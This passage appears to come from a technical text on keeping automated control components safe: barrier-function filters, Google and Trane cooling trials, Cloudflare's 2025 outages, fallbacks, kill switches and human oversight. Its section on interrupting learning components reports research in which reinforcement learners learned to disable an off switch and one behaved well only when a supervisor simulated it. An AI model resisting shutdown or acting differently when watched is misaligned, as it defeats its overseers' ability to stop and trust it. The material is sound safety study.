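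h(x_next) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x)

The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the share of the remaining distance that one step may use up. For the tank, h is 100 minus the level, so at a level of 90, h is 10. With γ = 0.3, the next value of h must be at least 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the level may rise to 93 at most. If the model proposes a rise of 2, the filter leaves it unchanged. If the model proposes a rise of 8 or 50, the filter reduces it to 3.

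If the model keeps proposing large rises, the permitted steps shrink to 2.1, then 1.47, then about 1.03, so the level approaches 100 without reaching it. A γ of 1 would allow a rise of 10 in one step, and a γ of 0.1 would allow a rise of only 1. If the level is already above 100, the condition requires it to come down. At 102, h is −2 and must rise to at least −1.4, so the next level can be no higher than 101.4.

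The filter has to predict the next state, and the prediction can be wrong. If rain can add up to 1 unit per step, the filter must allow for that full unit, so at a level of 90 the model may add only 2. At 99, the total permitted rise is 0.3, so the controller would have to remove at least 0.7 to stay within that limit in the heaviest rain. If the outlet can remove only 0.5 per step, no action satisfies the condition at levels above about 98.3, even though the tank is not yet full. Engineers have to find such states in advance and either widen the safety margin or provide a fallback.

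Jäger and colleagues compare the drawbacks of the two methods. A filter solves an optimisation problem while the system runs and can cause chattering, rapid switching that can wear out valves and motors. Simplex avoids the optimisation, but the advanced controller has only as much freedom as the verified recovery region allows.

Engineers can also discourage dangerous actions during training by penalizing the model for each one. A penalty only makes such actions less likely, whereas a filter can block them. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a cooling system that corrected the model's actions afterwards and broke temperature limits far less often than one that relied on penalties. The better system had also started by imitating an existing controller, so the correction may not account for the whole difference.

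### Google's data centres, 2016 to 2018

Google combined several of these limits in its work on cooling its data centres. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for fans, pumps and other cooling equipment, and staff decided whether to apply them. *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) reports energy savings of around 40% in those cooling systems.

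Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the system's recommendations had taught data-centre operators some useful practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so the operators asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. By August 2018, the system was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres while operators supervised it, which moved them from in the loop to on the loop.

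Every five minutes, the system went through these steps:

1. Software in the cloud collected readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discarded options in which it had low confidence and those that broke the operators' safety limits.
4. It chose the remaining option with the lowest predicted energy use and sent it to the data centre.
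5. The local control system checked the settings against its own limits before applying them.

The second check could catch a bad command caused by a fault in the cloud software. But if both lists of limits left out the same hazard, neither check would catch it. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, including automatic transfer to a neutral state after a violation and a smooth handover to avoid sudden changes. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the system would then follow conventional rules.

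Over nine months, the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12% to around 30% over performance before AI control. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that the team gave up some savings by deliberately keeping the system within a narrow operating range, which they planned to widen later. They do not estimate the lost savings.

All these figures come from Google. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites criticism that the 40% figure lacks peer review and reproducibility. The two figures also do not show that direct control saved less than advice, because they describe different systems and may use different baselines.

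### Two commercial buildings

A later experiment provides better evidence because it compared the learning component with a conventional controller at the same sites. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests by DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own actions. The two sites were a university cooling plant and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

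In each three-month test, the learning component and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The component used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site. Trane had tuned its rules beforehand, so the savings over a typical plant might be larger. But both tests took place between the warm and cool seasons, and the component saved less on hot days with heavy loads, when the equipment was already near full capacity.

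The component worked within 59 limits on its actions and 24 limits on their results. The table gives examples from the tests.

| Type of limit | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Chiller water between 40 and 52°F; one to three cooling towers | The command alone |
| Step size | Each setting changes only by whole multiples of a fixed amount | The command and the current setting |
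| Timing | Chillers turn on or off no more than once every two hours | The record of earlier commands |
| Result | Supply water stays at or below 45°F | A prediction of what the command will do |

The software could guarantee the limits on actions by never considering an action that broke one. For the limits on results, it relied on predictions from ten neural networks, adding one standard deviation to their average as a margin. Suppose the limit is 45°F and the average prediction is 44.4°F. If the standard deviation is 0.4°F, the total is 44.8°F and the software allows the action. If the networks disagree more and the standard deviation is 0.8°F, the total is 45.2°F and the software rejects the action. The margin does not help if all ten networks make the same mistake.

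The software retrained the networks every day, so the component was adaptive. The limits on actions did not depend on the training and stayed just as strict after a bad update. The limits on results relied on the networks themselves, so a bad update could have weakened them even if nobody changed their numerical values. In about 5% of its decisions, the component tried promising but uncertain actions to learn from them, and these had to pass the same checks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the two buildings as reinforcement learning but not Google's data centres, citing the lack of a public primary source. However, Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres.

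Trane's rules controlled each plant by default, and an operator had to flip a switch before the component could take over. Control went back to the rules automatically if the component broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or could not find a permitted action. Staff at either company could also switch the component off if they were uncomfortable with what it was doing. After that, only a person at Trane could turn it back on, whereas a standard Simplex monitor returns control to the component automatically.

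The component kept within its limits on results most of the time, about as often as Trane's rules did. The tests were too short to show how much each safeguard contributed.

### Cooling products in use now

Several companies, including Vigilent, Phaidra and Etalytics, now sell software that sets cooling equipment automatically (Smolaks, 2025, *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*). Vigilent has used machine learning for cooling since 2008 and says that its product has never caused an outage. It credits safeguards that turn the cooling up to full when the AI control has a problem. Full cooling is a convenient safe state for a data centre because it protects the servers, although it wastes energy. The safeguards may have been needed often, even though Vigilent reports no outages.

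Phaidra's *Breakthrough AI driven liquid cooling management* reports the supplier's own results from live tests on clusters of AI chips, including some at the cloud company CoreWeave. When the computing load rose suddenly, the temperature overshot its target by 75% to 80% less than with well-tuned conventional controllers. Phaidra says that CoreWeave is extending the system throughout its liquid-cooled data centres. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a working data centre where a model trained on recorded data produced energy savings of 14% to 21%.

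*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes the use of reinforcement learning in full-scale data centres as still at an early stage. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that published savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site can achieve.

Most data centre operators remain reluctant to let AI control equipment, even within fixed limits. In Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026), 31% of respondents would allow a properly trained AI system to control equipment settings such as cooling temperatures within set ranges, down from 35% a year earlier. 71% would let one analyse sensor data or prioritise alarms. The survey did not specify the type of AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of chatbots.

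### Where limits fail

For the tank, h is a simple subtraction. A safe region is much harder to define for a component that interprets camera images. A rule that a car must stay two metres from every pedestrian refers to positions, but the camera supplies pixels, and the National Academies note that it is unclear how to specify formally that an image contains a car. Zheng and colleagues propose that the software first turn the image into an explicit map of objects and then apply the limits to the map. But if the map leaves out a pedestrian, the software cannot check the car's distance from that person. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors carry over into such maps, and recommend that the perception component report when it is uncertain or does not recognise something.

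When a car's vision system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies suggest that the car slow down and move closer until the system can recognise it. This works only if the system can detect that the object is unfamiliar. Neural networks tend to learn only the features they need for their training task, so a network may not distinguish a new kind of object from a familiar one.

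A limit can also fail because a sensor is wrong. Suppose the tank's sensor reads 5 units too low, so the true level is 95 when the reading is 90. The filter allows a rise of 3 and then one of 2.1. The reading is now 95.1, but the true level is 100.1, which is over the tank's limit even though both steps satisfied the barrier condition.

Luo and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a real plant, where the temperature sensor in a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor in the main supply pipe. The supply pipe had a limit of 45°F, and the component learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the supply sensor would read 45°F. They present this as an improvement, and it was one if the supply sensor was accurate. If that sensor was reading 2°F too low, the water was too warm even though the check showed no violation. Luo and colleagues also found that some sensors and their limits used different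 units.

Limits that are too tight can remove the benefit of using a model. In the building tests, the limits sometimes conflicted, leaving no permitted action. In other cases, Trane's own rules led to actions that the component was not allowed to take. The facility managers had never needed to write their limits down so precisely, and the companies spent a lot of time correcting them. Some of the limits were plainly wrong, but there is also pressure to relax correct limits, because the lost savings appear in every month's energy bill while a limit that prevents a rare accident may seem useless for years.

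Finally, a series of actions can do harm even if each action passes its check. Suppose the transformer battery holds 8 megawatt-hours and is full at one in the afternoon. If the model discharges it at the permitted 2 megawatts, the battery is empty by five, just before the evening peak. The barrier condition can prevent this if the engineers define h in terms of the remaining charge, since the condition then constrains the charge at every step. But it protects only the quantities they thought to include. Even with this condition in place, components that each stay within their own limits can work against one another.

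The two-hour rule for chillers limits a sequence of actions, and it was difficult to combine with the model. Before turning off a chiller, the component needed a prediction of whether the others could supply enough cooling for the next two hours, but its networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The engineers therefore used fixed rules to choose how many chillers to run and left the other settings to the model.

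## Override, fallback and shutdown

Limits and filters correct individual commands but leave the component in control. If the component keeps proposing bad commands or stops responding, the operator has to take it out of service, switch to the fallback and later decide whether to restore it.

### Withdrawing a component

Suppose the supervisor of the transformer battery wants to replace the model with its fallback, a fixed timetable. The withdrawal has six steps:

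1. An alarm, a broken limit or the supervisor's own judgement triggers it.
2. Someone with the authority to act decides to withdraw the model.
3. A stop command travels to the battery's power electronics.
4. The model releases control and the timetable program takes over.
5. The battery runs on the timetable while engineers look for the cause.
6. The operator checks the conditions for return and puts the model back in control.

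The trigger should also cover missing commands, because a crashed model may raise no alarm. Engineers can add a watchdog timer, which starts the withdrawal if no valid command arrives within a set time. For a battery that normally receives a command every five seconds, the limit might be 15 seconds.

Before anything goes wrong, the operator should decide who has authority to intervene. If the supervisor must first reach a manager by phone, the wait counts towards her intervention time. In the Trane building tests, more people could stop the component than restart it. This arrangement makes sense when an unnecessary stop wastes only some energy, but less so when the stop itself can do harm.

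In the ISO/IEC specification on controllability, a control point is a place where someone can act on a system. It can be a physical switch, a software function or a signal receiver. If a "manual" button on a supervisor's screen sends its request to the computer that runs the model, the button will not work when that computer hangs. A separate connection to the power electronics avoids this.

ISO/IEC divides a transfer of control into disengagement, in which one controller releases the control points, and engagement, in which another takes them over. If the model releases the battery before the timetable program is ready, nothing controls the battery. If the model does not release it, the two programs can send conflicting commands. The power electronics should therefore confirm which program is controlling them.

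The battery may also be partway through an action when the timetable program takes over. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025), which deals with software agents, notes that designers must decide whether an interrupted system should abort its current action or finish the step, and how to reverse recent actions safely. If the battery is discharging at 2 megawatts and the timetable calls for zero, an abrupt change puts 2 megawatts back on the transformer at once. The timetable program should start from the current setting and move gradually to its own.

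Transfers of control can fail. ISO/IEC describes a system that returns to its original state after a failed change, then tries again or stays there. That could be dangerous for an override, because the faulty model is in control in the original state. A failed override should instead hand control to something that needs neither the model nor the timetable program, such as a simple timetable stored in the power electronics. Even a successful transfer does not undo earlier commands, so the timetable program may take over a battery that the model has already emptied.

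While the model is withdrawn, engineers can let it keep making proposals without sending them to the battery, and so check whether a repair has worked before the model affects the transformer again. Even if the fault has disappeared, it is reasonable to return the model to service only after engineers have found the cause, tested the correction on a recording of the fault and obtained approval from a named person.

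### Choosing a fallback

| Fallback | Example | Most useful when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional algorithm | A fixed timetable for the battery | The model itself is unreliable | Usually less efficient, and may use the same faulty sensor |
| Earlier model | Last month's load forecast | An update made the model worse | Its training data are even older |
| Last known good configuration | The settings or input file from before a change | A change around the model caused the fault | Goes out of date and may not fit newer software |
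| Manual operation | The supervisor sets the battery's power | Conditions are unusual but change slowly | Needs trained staff, who can manage only a few units |
| Shutdown | A machine tool stops | Stopping harms nobody | Ends the service |

The right fallback depends on the fault. If a new night tariff has made the load forecast wrong, last month's model will not help, because its training data also predates the tariff. Even the fixed timetable may be wrong if it reflects the old pattern of demand. But if a faulty update caused the problem, the earlier model may work perfectly.

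Manual operation has limited capacity. If one person needs a minute to set the radio carriers in each cell of a mobile network, 1,000 cells take nearly 17 hours. Staff can more realistically send one simple command to all the cells, such as switching every carrier on, and accept the higher energy use. A fallback can also become inadequate over the years if the operator comes to rely on the model's better performance.

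### Failing open and failing closed

Software engineers say that a system fails open if it lets everything through when a check cannot run, and fails closed if it blocks everything. An electronic door lock that fails open in a power cut lets people escape from a fire, while one that fails closed keeps burglars out. Electrical engineers use the words the other way round, because an open circuit breaker stops the current.

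A rough comparison of costs can guide the choice. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, H the average cost of letting a harmful one through and B the average cost of blocking a harmless one, failing open costs less when

p × H < (1 − p) × B

Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, H the loss from admitting a harmful request, and B the loss from blocking a legitimate one. When a filter fails, it can admit every request (fail open), with an expected loss of pH per request, or block every request (fail closed), with an expected loss of (1 − p)B. If a website's filter against automated visitors has assumed values of p = 0.3, H = 1 and B = 5, the expected losses are 0.3 and 3.5, so it should fail open. For a login check with p = 0.01, H = 10,000 and B = 10, they are 100 and 9.9, so it should fail closed. This comparison assumes that p stays the same during the failure, but attackers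 who can crash the check deliberately will send more harmful requests once it fails open.

With physical equipment, there may be no harmless way to block everything. Switching off the battery leaves the whole evening load on the transformer, and switching off the traffic signals at a busy junction leaves drivers and pedestrians to work out who goes first. Where people depend on the service, the operator has to keep it running after withdrawing the model. Mushkani's *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) proposes fallbacks that do this. Traffic signals would switch to a fixed plan with a walk phase for pedestrians in every cycle. A power distributor short of supply would rotate the cuts among its customers and exempt clinics and lifts.

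In a conventional car, the driver is the fallback. ISO 26262, a safety standard for electronics in cars, defines controllability in terms of the driver's ability to avoid harm by reacting in time. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) point out that this definition assumes an attentive driver and cannot apply directly to driverless vehicles. They propose extending the definition to cover the vehicle's own fallback capability. A driverless car that has to leave the motorway after a fault still needs steering, brakes and enough sensing to find a safe place to stop, so the fallback cannot depend on the parts that have failed.

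### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors. Programs called proxies process each request, and one of their modules uses a machine-learning model to score whether the request comes from a bot (an automated program). Website owners can block requests based on the score. The model needs a feature file, which lists the traits it uses to make its prediction. Cloudflare (2025) reports that it generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network so that the model could keep up with new bots.

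At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the access permissions of a database. The query that built the feature file did not specify a database, so after the change it also returned entries from a second one, which added duplicates to the file. The proxies had reserved memory for 200 features, far more than the 60 or so in use, but the new file contained more than 200. The newer version of the proxy could not handle this error and crashed, so visitors saw an error page.

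The older version of the proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Website owners who blocked bots turned away many real visitors, because this default failed closed for them. It failed open for customers who did not use the score, and they noticed nothing.

The newer proxies crashed while loading the model's input file, and the zeros on the older ones appeared because the software could not generate proper scores, so neither problem was a wrong prediction by the model. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, also traced the errors to the bot-management module and found that servers were failing to process requests rather than losing their network connections.

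The fault was hard to diagnose because it came and went. Engineers were updating the database in stages, so each five-minute run could produce a good file or a bad one, and the whole network recovered and failed again. They suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, coincidentally went down at the same time.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
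| 11:28 | First errors in customer traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers reduce the impact by routing two services around the newer proxy |
| 13:37 | They are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop the production of new files and test an older one |
| 14:30 | A correct file reaches the whole network, and most services recover |
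| 17:06 | All services work normally |

Cloudflare's summary gives 11:20 as the start of the outage, but its detailed timeline gives 11:28. Counting from 11:28, detection took 3 minutes, diagnosis 126 and the main repair 53, a total of just over three hours. A kill switch to disable the bot module immediately could have shortened the repair. It would have shortened the diagnosis only if engineers had tried it before they were sure of the cause.

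Engineers returned to the last known good configuration by manually inserting an older feature file and restarting the proxies. As service recovered, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the dashboard where customers manage their settings, and it worked poorly from 14:40 to 15:30. Earlier in the outage, most customers could not log in because the login page used another Cloudflare service that had failed. A customer who wanted to turn off bot blocking might therefore have been unable to reach the setting.

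Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies that had worked around the outage, such as who approved their emergency routing changes and whether they had a plan to reverse them. An improvised fallback has no conditions for switching back, so it can easily become permanent.

### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

After the November outage, Cloudflare's first list of improvements included more global kill switches. Seventeen days later, an existing kill switch caused another outage, which involved no machine-learning model.

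In its report on the second outage, Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers were responding to a newly disclosed security flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. To detect attacks, they increased the amount of each request the firewall could examine from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. While releasing this change gradually, they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they turned it off with the kill switch. That command went through a different system, which reached every server within seconds.

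The testing tool used an "execute" rule, which starts another set of rules. Engineers had used the kill switch several times before and followed the standard procedure, but they had never applied it to an execute rule. The software skipped the rule as intended. A later line of code then looked for the rule's results, found none and failed. The bug had been there for many years.

The change went out at 08:47 UTC, and automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and by 09:12 all traffic was flowing again, about 25 minutes after the start. The failure affected customers who used both the older proxy and Cloudflare's managed firewall rules. They accounted for about 28% of the company's HTTP traffic.

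The newer proxy, in which engineers had rewritten this code in another programming language, did not have the bug. In November, the newer proxy had crashed, while the older one had kept running but produced useless scores. The two proxies failed in different ways, as the two controllers in a Simplex architecture should, and neither was safer in general.

### What makes an override dependable

An override has to be independent of the thing it stops. Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own security products, so a large outage could lock engineers out of the tools they needed to fix it. Cloudflare later reported that it had built backup login routes for 18 key services. A grid company with a model that controls its battery could similarly check whether the supervisor can still stop the model if the model's computer, the office network and the login system all fail together.

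The number of servers a stop command reaches at once should also depend on how urgent the command is. If the December command had first gone to a random 1% of servers, the same bug would have affected about 0.28% of traffic. However, two trial stages of five minutes each would delay the command to the last servers by ten minutes, which is too long if a faulty component is doing damage everywhere. The operator can keep the immediate, global command for emergencies and use stages for everything else. The December command turned off an unneeded testing tool, which was not an emergency, so the delay would have done almost no harm.

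Cloudflare now releases most internal configuration changes in stages. Its Snapstone system sends a change to part of the network, monitors for errors and automatically reverses the change if they appear. For some services, Cloudflare also runs separate copies for different groups of customers and updates the free customers first. This protects the most critical services but exposes free customers to bad updates first.

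Cloudflare also changed its software so that a proxy that cannot read a new feature file should keep the old one, which Cloudflare calls failing stale. If there is no usable old file, the proxy should fail open and let traffic through. For other services, engineers have chosen between failing open and closed case by case. Failing stale is a good default for a file that changes little in an hour, but the operator needs an alarm when it happens. Otherwise, a model using an old file may look healthy while it misses new kinds of bot.

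Regular drills matter because a fallback that nobody uses can break without anyone noticing. If hidden faults occur at an average rate of λ per year and the operator tests the fallback every T years, the share of time in which it would not work is roughly

λ × T / 2

For a fallback that breaks once in five years on average, λ is 0.2. It would be out of order about 10% of the time with a yearly test and about 0.8% with a monthly test. The formula assumes that every test finds every fault and that repairs are immediate. Cloudflare's kill switch had worked in earlier incidents, but none had involved an execute rule, so those successes provided no evidence about the code that failed. Drills therefore need to cover each type of target and each state in which staff might use the override.

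On 7 April 2026, more than 200 Cloudflare staff took part in a drill of the emergency procedures. People forget procedures they never use, and a drill can also reveal that a password has expired or that the only person who knows a system is on holiday.

A full drill should end with the component back in service, because restarting it can cause problems that a test of only stopping the component will not reveal. The login backlog in November came after the main repair, when the feature file was already correct. Power companies have a similar problem after a blackout, when heaters and refrigerators all start at once and demand exceeds its normal level.

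Cloudflare says the completed work would have prevented both outages, but this is its own assessment of two failures its engineers already understood. Both came from code that assumed its input would always be valid. Cloudflare now has written rules against this, and AI tools check for violations during code reviews. The rules should prevent repeats of known mistakes, but they give less assurance about faults nobody has yet described.

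### A proposed right to override

In the withdrawals described so far, the operator or supplier decides. Mushkani argues that residents should also have a say when automated systems control a city's power, buildings or traffic. Laws such as the EU's AI Act require a way to stop high-risk systems but, he argues, do not fully specify who outside the operating organisation may use it. His "right to override" is a proposal, with three levels:

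| Level | Who may act | Reason | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator stop | Duty engineers | Immediate risk to safety or to the system | 4 hours |
| Municipal pause | A designated city official | Measures of fairness, accessibility or service quality pass set thresholds | 72 hours |
| Civic board hold | A standing board that includes community representatives | Serious, persistent or systemic effects | 30 days |

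Each time an operator stopped the system, engineers would have to log the stop for review. A hold by a civic board would require a public notice and a plan to reduce the harm. At every level, control would pass to a fallback that engineers had already tested.

One of the triggers is a disparity ratio, which divides the harm to a particular group, relative to the group's normal demand, by the same figure for everyone else. If customers with medical needs lose 6% of their electricity in a power shortage and other customers lose 4%, the ratio is 6/4 = 1.5. This is above the suggested threshold of 1.2, so the city could intervene.

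Mushkani tested the idea in simulations with invented data. In a power shortage, the ratio fell from 5.61 to 0.69, while the total cut stayed at 76.51 megawatt-hours. Cuts to the other customers rose from 26.78 to 62.29 megawatt-hours. In the traffic simulation, the median wait for pedestrians fell from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds, and the average delay for vehicles rose by 6 seconds. The power result may overstate the improvement possible in practice, because the original controller's cost weights disadvantaged the protected group. The simulations show that the fallbacks can shift harm between groups, but do not test whether a civic board would make good decisions.

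The time limits prevent a temporary stop from becoming permanent without review. They also need a rule for when a limit expires before engineers have found the cause. Cloudflare took more than five and a half hours to restore all its services in November, longer than the four-hour limit on an operator stop. If control returned automatically at the deadline, an unrepaired component could regain control. Requiring someone to renew the stop or approve the return would be safer.

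### Interrupting a component that learns

Overrides can also affect what a component learns. They do not change the later behaviour of a frozen component, but an adaptive component that uses reinforcement learning may start to avoid situations in which people intervene, because an interruption changes the rewards it receives.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half of the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it receives no reward. This lowers the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, ignoring the time it takes to go out, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner considers the outdoor work more important. A learner could likewise come to disable its own stop button if that increased its reward.

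Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it still learns the behavior that would be best if no more occurred. In their method, an interruption temporarily replaces the learner's actions, so that the interruption does not appear to be part of the task. Whether this is enough to make a learner safely interruptible depends on the learning algorithm.

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms. Both keep an estimate, Q, of the long-term reward from each action in each state. After an action that earns the reward r, they adjust the estimate towards a target:

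Q-learning target = r + γ × (highest Q in the next state)

Sarsa target = r + γ × (Q of the action actually taken next)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose the immediate reward r is 0, γ is 0.9, and in the next state continuing is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0. The Q-learning target is 9 whether or not someone interrupts. The Sarsa target is 9 if the component continues and 0 if someone stops it. If someone interrupts half the time, the Sarsa target averages 4.5, so a component trained with Sarsa would learn to choose an alternative worth 6, while one trained with Q-learning would not.

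Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning reaches the correct estimates in the limit despite interruptions. Ordinary Sarsa does not, but a slightly modified version does. When calculating the target, this version uses an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the interruption imposed.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states, each of which the learner can reach from any other. The learner must also try every action in every state infinitely often, while its deliberate exploration gradually fades. The rewards must be bounded, and the learning steps must shrink at a suitable rate. Real equipment violates these conditions because, for example, a burned-out transformer cannot return to its earlier state. The paper also assumes that the designer has chosen the right reward.

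The proof also relies on the learner ignoring some stop commands, with a probability that falls towards zero. If every interruption succeeded, the learner might never try some actions often enough to judge them. Under one of the suggested schedules, with its constant set to 1, the learner ignores 10% of stop commands after 100 visits to a state and 1% after 10,000. A smaller constant lowers these percentages but also reduces exploration. A grid company could hardly accept such a stop button on live equipment, so the method is better suited to training in a simulator.

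*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) attributes the difference between algorithms that ignore interruptions and those that learn to prevent them to whether an algorithm learns the value of the behaviour it is following, as Sarsa does, or of another behaviour, as Q-learning does. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this explanation fails for one version of Sarsa, which learns from its own policy and still ignores interruptions. They tested several algorithms on a small grid with an off switch. Q-learning and that version of Sarsa left the switch alone. A version of Sarsa that learned from the executed actions learned to disable the switch, as did an evolution strategy, a method that searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward.

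In another test, a supervisor simulated each learner's behaviour before allowing it to act for real. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy learned to do the task properly in the simulation and exploit a flaw in the reward in the real setting. This shows that a component can learn to pass a check in simulation while behaving differently in real use. The environments were tiny and artificial, however, so we can infer little about how often this would happen in a power grid.

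Ignoring interventions has a disadvantage too. In a third test, the algorithms that left the off switch alone also failed to avoid a simulated drink that made their later actions unreliable. In a factory, such a learner might not account for a worn valve that no longer follows its commands. Another problem arises when several learners share a system, such as batteries on the same grid. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes that they can learn from one another's interruptions, and that the 2016 result does not naturally extend to them.

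Frozen components can have a related problem when engineers retrain them on records that include overrides. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing the interrupted histories is also likely to introduce a bias. If the supervisor intervened mostly on hot evenings, the remaining data would contain too few hot evenings, and the next version of the model would be trained least on the conditions that had most often required intervention.

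## Human supervision in practice

An override helps only if the supervisor uses it in time. Her chances of doing so depend first on how the operator divides the work between her and the component.

### Dividing the work

| Arrangement | What the supervisor does | Suitable task | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Confirms or rejects each proposal | A few decisions a day, with hours to think | Takes too many people as volume grows |
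| Approve consequential actions | Sees only proposals above a threshold | Reconnecting customers after a fault | A badly set threshold hides dangerous proposals from her |
| Watch and intervene | Follows a display and takes over if necessary | Steady operation that changes slowly | Attention fades, and taking over needs time |
| Review afterwards | Checks a sample of past decisions | Frequent decisions with small, reversible effects | Comes too late to prevent the first harm |

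A supervisor can practically approve every action when there are few decisions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, a tool that offers control-room staff several plans for relieving congestion on the transmission grid over the next 24 hours and leaves the choice to them. This would not work for the transformer battery, which receives a command every five seconds, or 720 an hour. A supervisor who spent 10 seconds reading each proposal would need two hours to get through one hour's worth.

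Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, would require human approval before actions such as restoring service after a failure, where an error could do major harm. For predictive maintenance and steady operation, they recommend that a person watch and be able to take over. Where equipment must react within milliseconds, they accept automation without routine human involvement, provided the design itself ensures safety. In a crisis, they want people to set the goals and limits, because the trade-offs are political as well as technical. *Operator-Controlled 6G* (2026) proposes a similar role for people in the daily running of mobile networks, where they would set objectives and exception thresholds and software would make the individual decisions.

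Reviewing commands afterwards takes little time, but small samples often miss errors. Suppose 0.5% of the battery's 17,280 daily commands are wrong, or about 86 a day. A random sample of 100 commands has a 39% chance of containing at least one of them. Sampling 100 commands from each day for a week raises the chance to 97%, but the battery would have carried out about 600 wrong commands by then.

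Several people can share the work of supervision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which engineers look for trends across many decisions. A supervisor who sees one odd load forecast cannot tell whether it reflects drift or a chance error, but an engineer with a month of forecasts often can. The paper adds a third layer for checking compliance with rules and contracts.

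### Routing decisions by criticality

Approving only the consequential actions requires some way to pick them out. Sharma (2026), in *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks*, proposes software that intercepts each decision in a mobile network before it takes effect and gives it a score. Sharma works at Ericsson, which makes network equipment. The score is

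scope + action type + 1.5 × service + autonomy + reversibility + 1.5 × pattern

| Rating | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 1: a single network element | 4: the whole network |
| Action type | 0: reading data | 4: shutdown |
| Service affected | 1: simple connected devices | 4: emergency services |
| Autonomy of the component | 0: advisory | 2: autonomous |
| Reversibility | 0: immediate | 2: irreversible |
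| Recent pattern | 0: normal | 2: contradictory commands, or many components acting on one target |

The maximum score is 21. A decision that scores up to 4 takes effect at once, and the software logs it. From 5, the software compares the decision with fixed limits. From 9, it sends the decision to an independent validator, which can be a different model or a set of rules. From 13, it sends the decision to three validators, and two must agree, or all three if the decision affects emergency services.

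In Sharma's example, an energy-saving component proposes switching off a cell that has no traffic but provides the only emergency coverage in its area. The score is 1 + 3 + 6 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 13. Two of the three validators object, so the software blocks the action and notifies the operator.

A high score therefore sends a decision to automated validators, and a person becomes involved only when they block or escalate the action. This saves a great deal of human time, but nobody sees the decisions that the validators wrongly accept.

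The score in the example is also exactly at the threshold. If the operator had classed the component as supervised instead of autonomous, the score would have been 12 and one validator would have decided instead of three. One of the three, a rule-based program, approved the action because the cell had no traffic. If the software had consulted only that validator, the area would have lost its emergency coverage. Sharma acknowledges that small changes in the weights can move decisions between levels, and recommends a trial period in which the software only logs its verdicts.

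Two other details affect how many decisions reach a person. Sharma requires the software to escalate high-scoring decisions if no validator is available, but elsewhere has it fall back to the fixed limits if there are too few sufficiently different validators, in which case a decision could go ahead without anyone seeing it. The pattern rating looks for repeated actions on the same target, so a component that switched off 200 neighbouring cells one after another might not raise the rating.

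Sharma has not tested the proposal on a network. He evaluates it by matching its features to a list of known threats and to legal requirements, and by working through the one example. He does not estimate how many decisions would reach a person, which determines whether an operator could afford the staff to review them. If a network made 100,000 decisions a day and escalated 0.1% of them, reviewing them at five minutes each would take about one working shift a day, or about ten shifts if it escalated 1%.

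### How often people catch a wrong output

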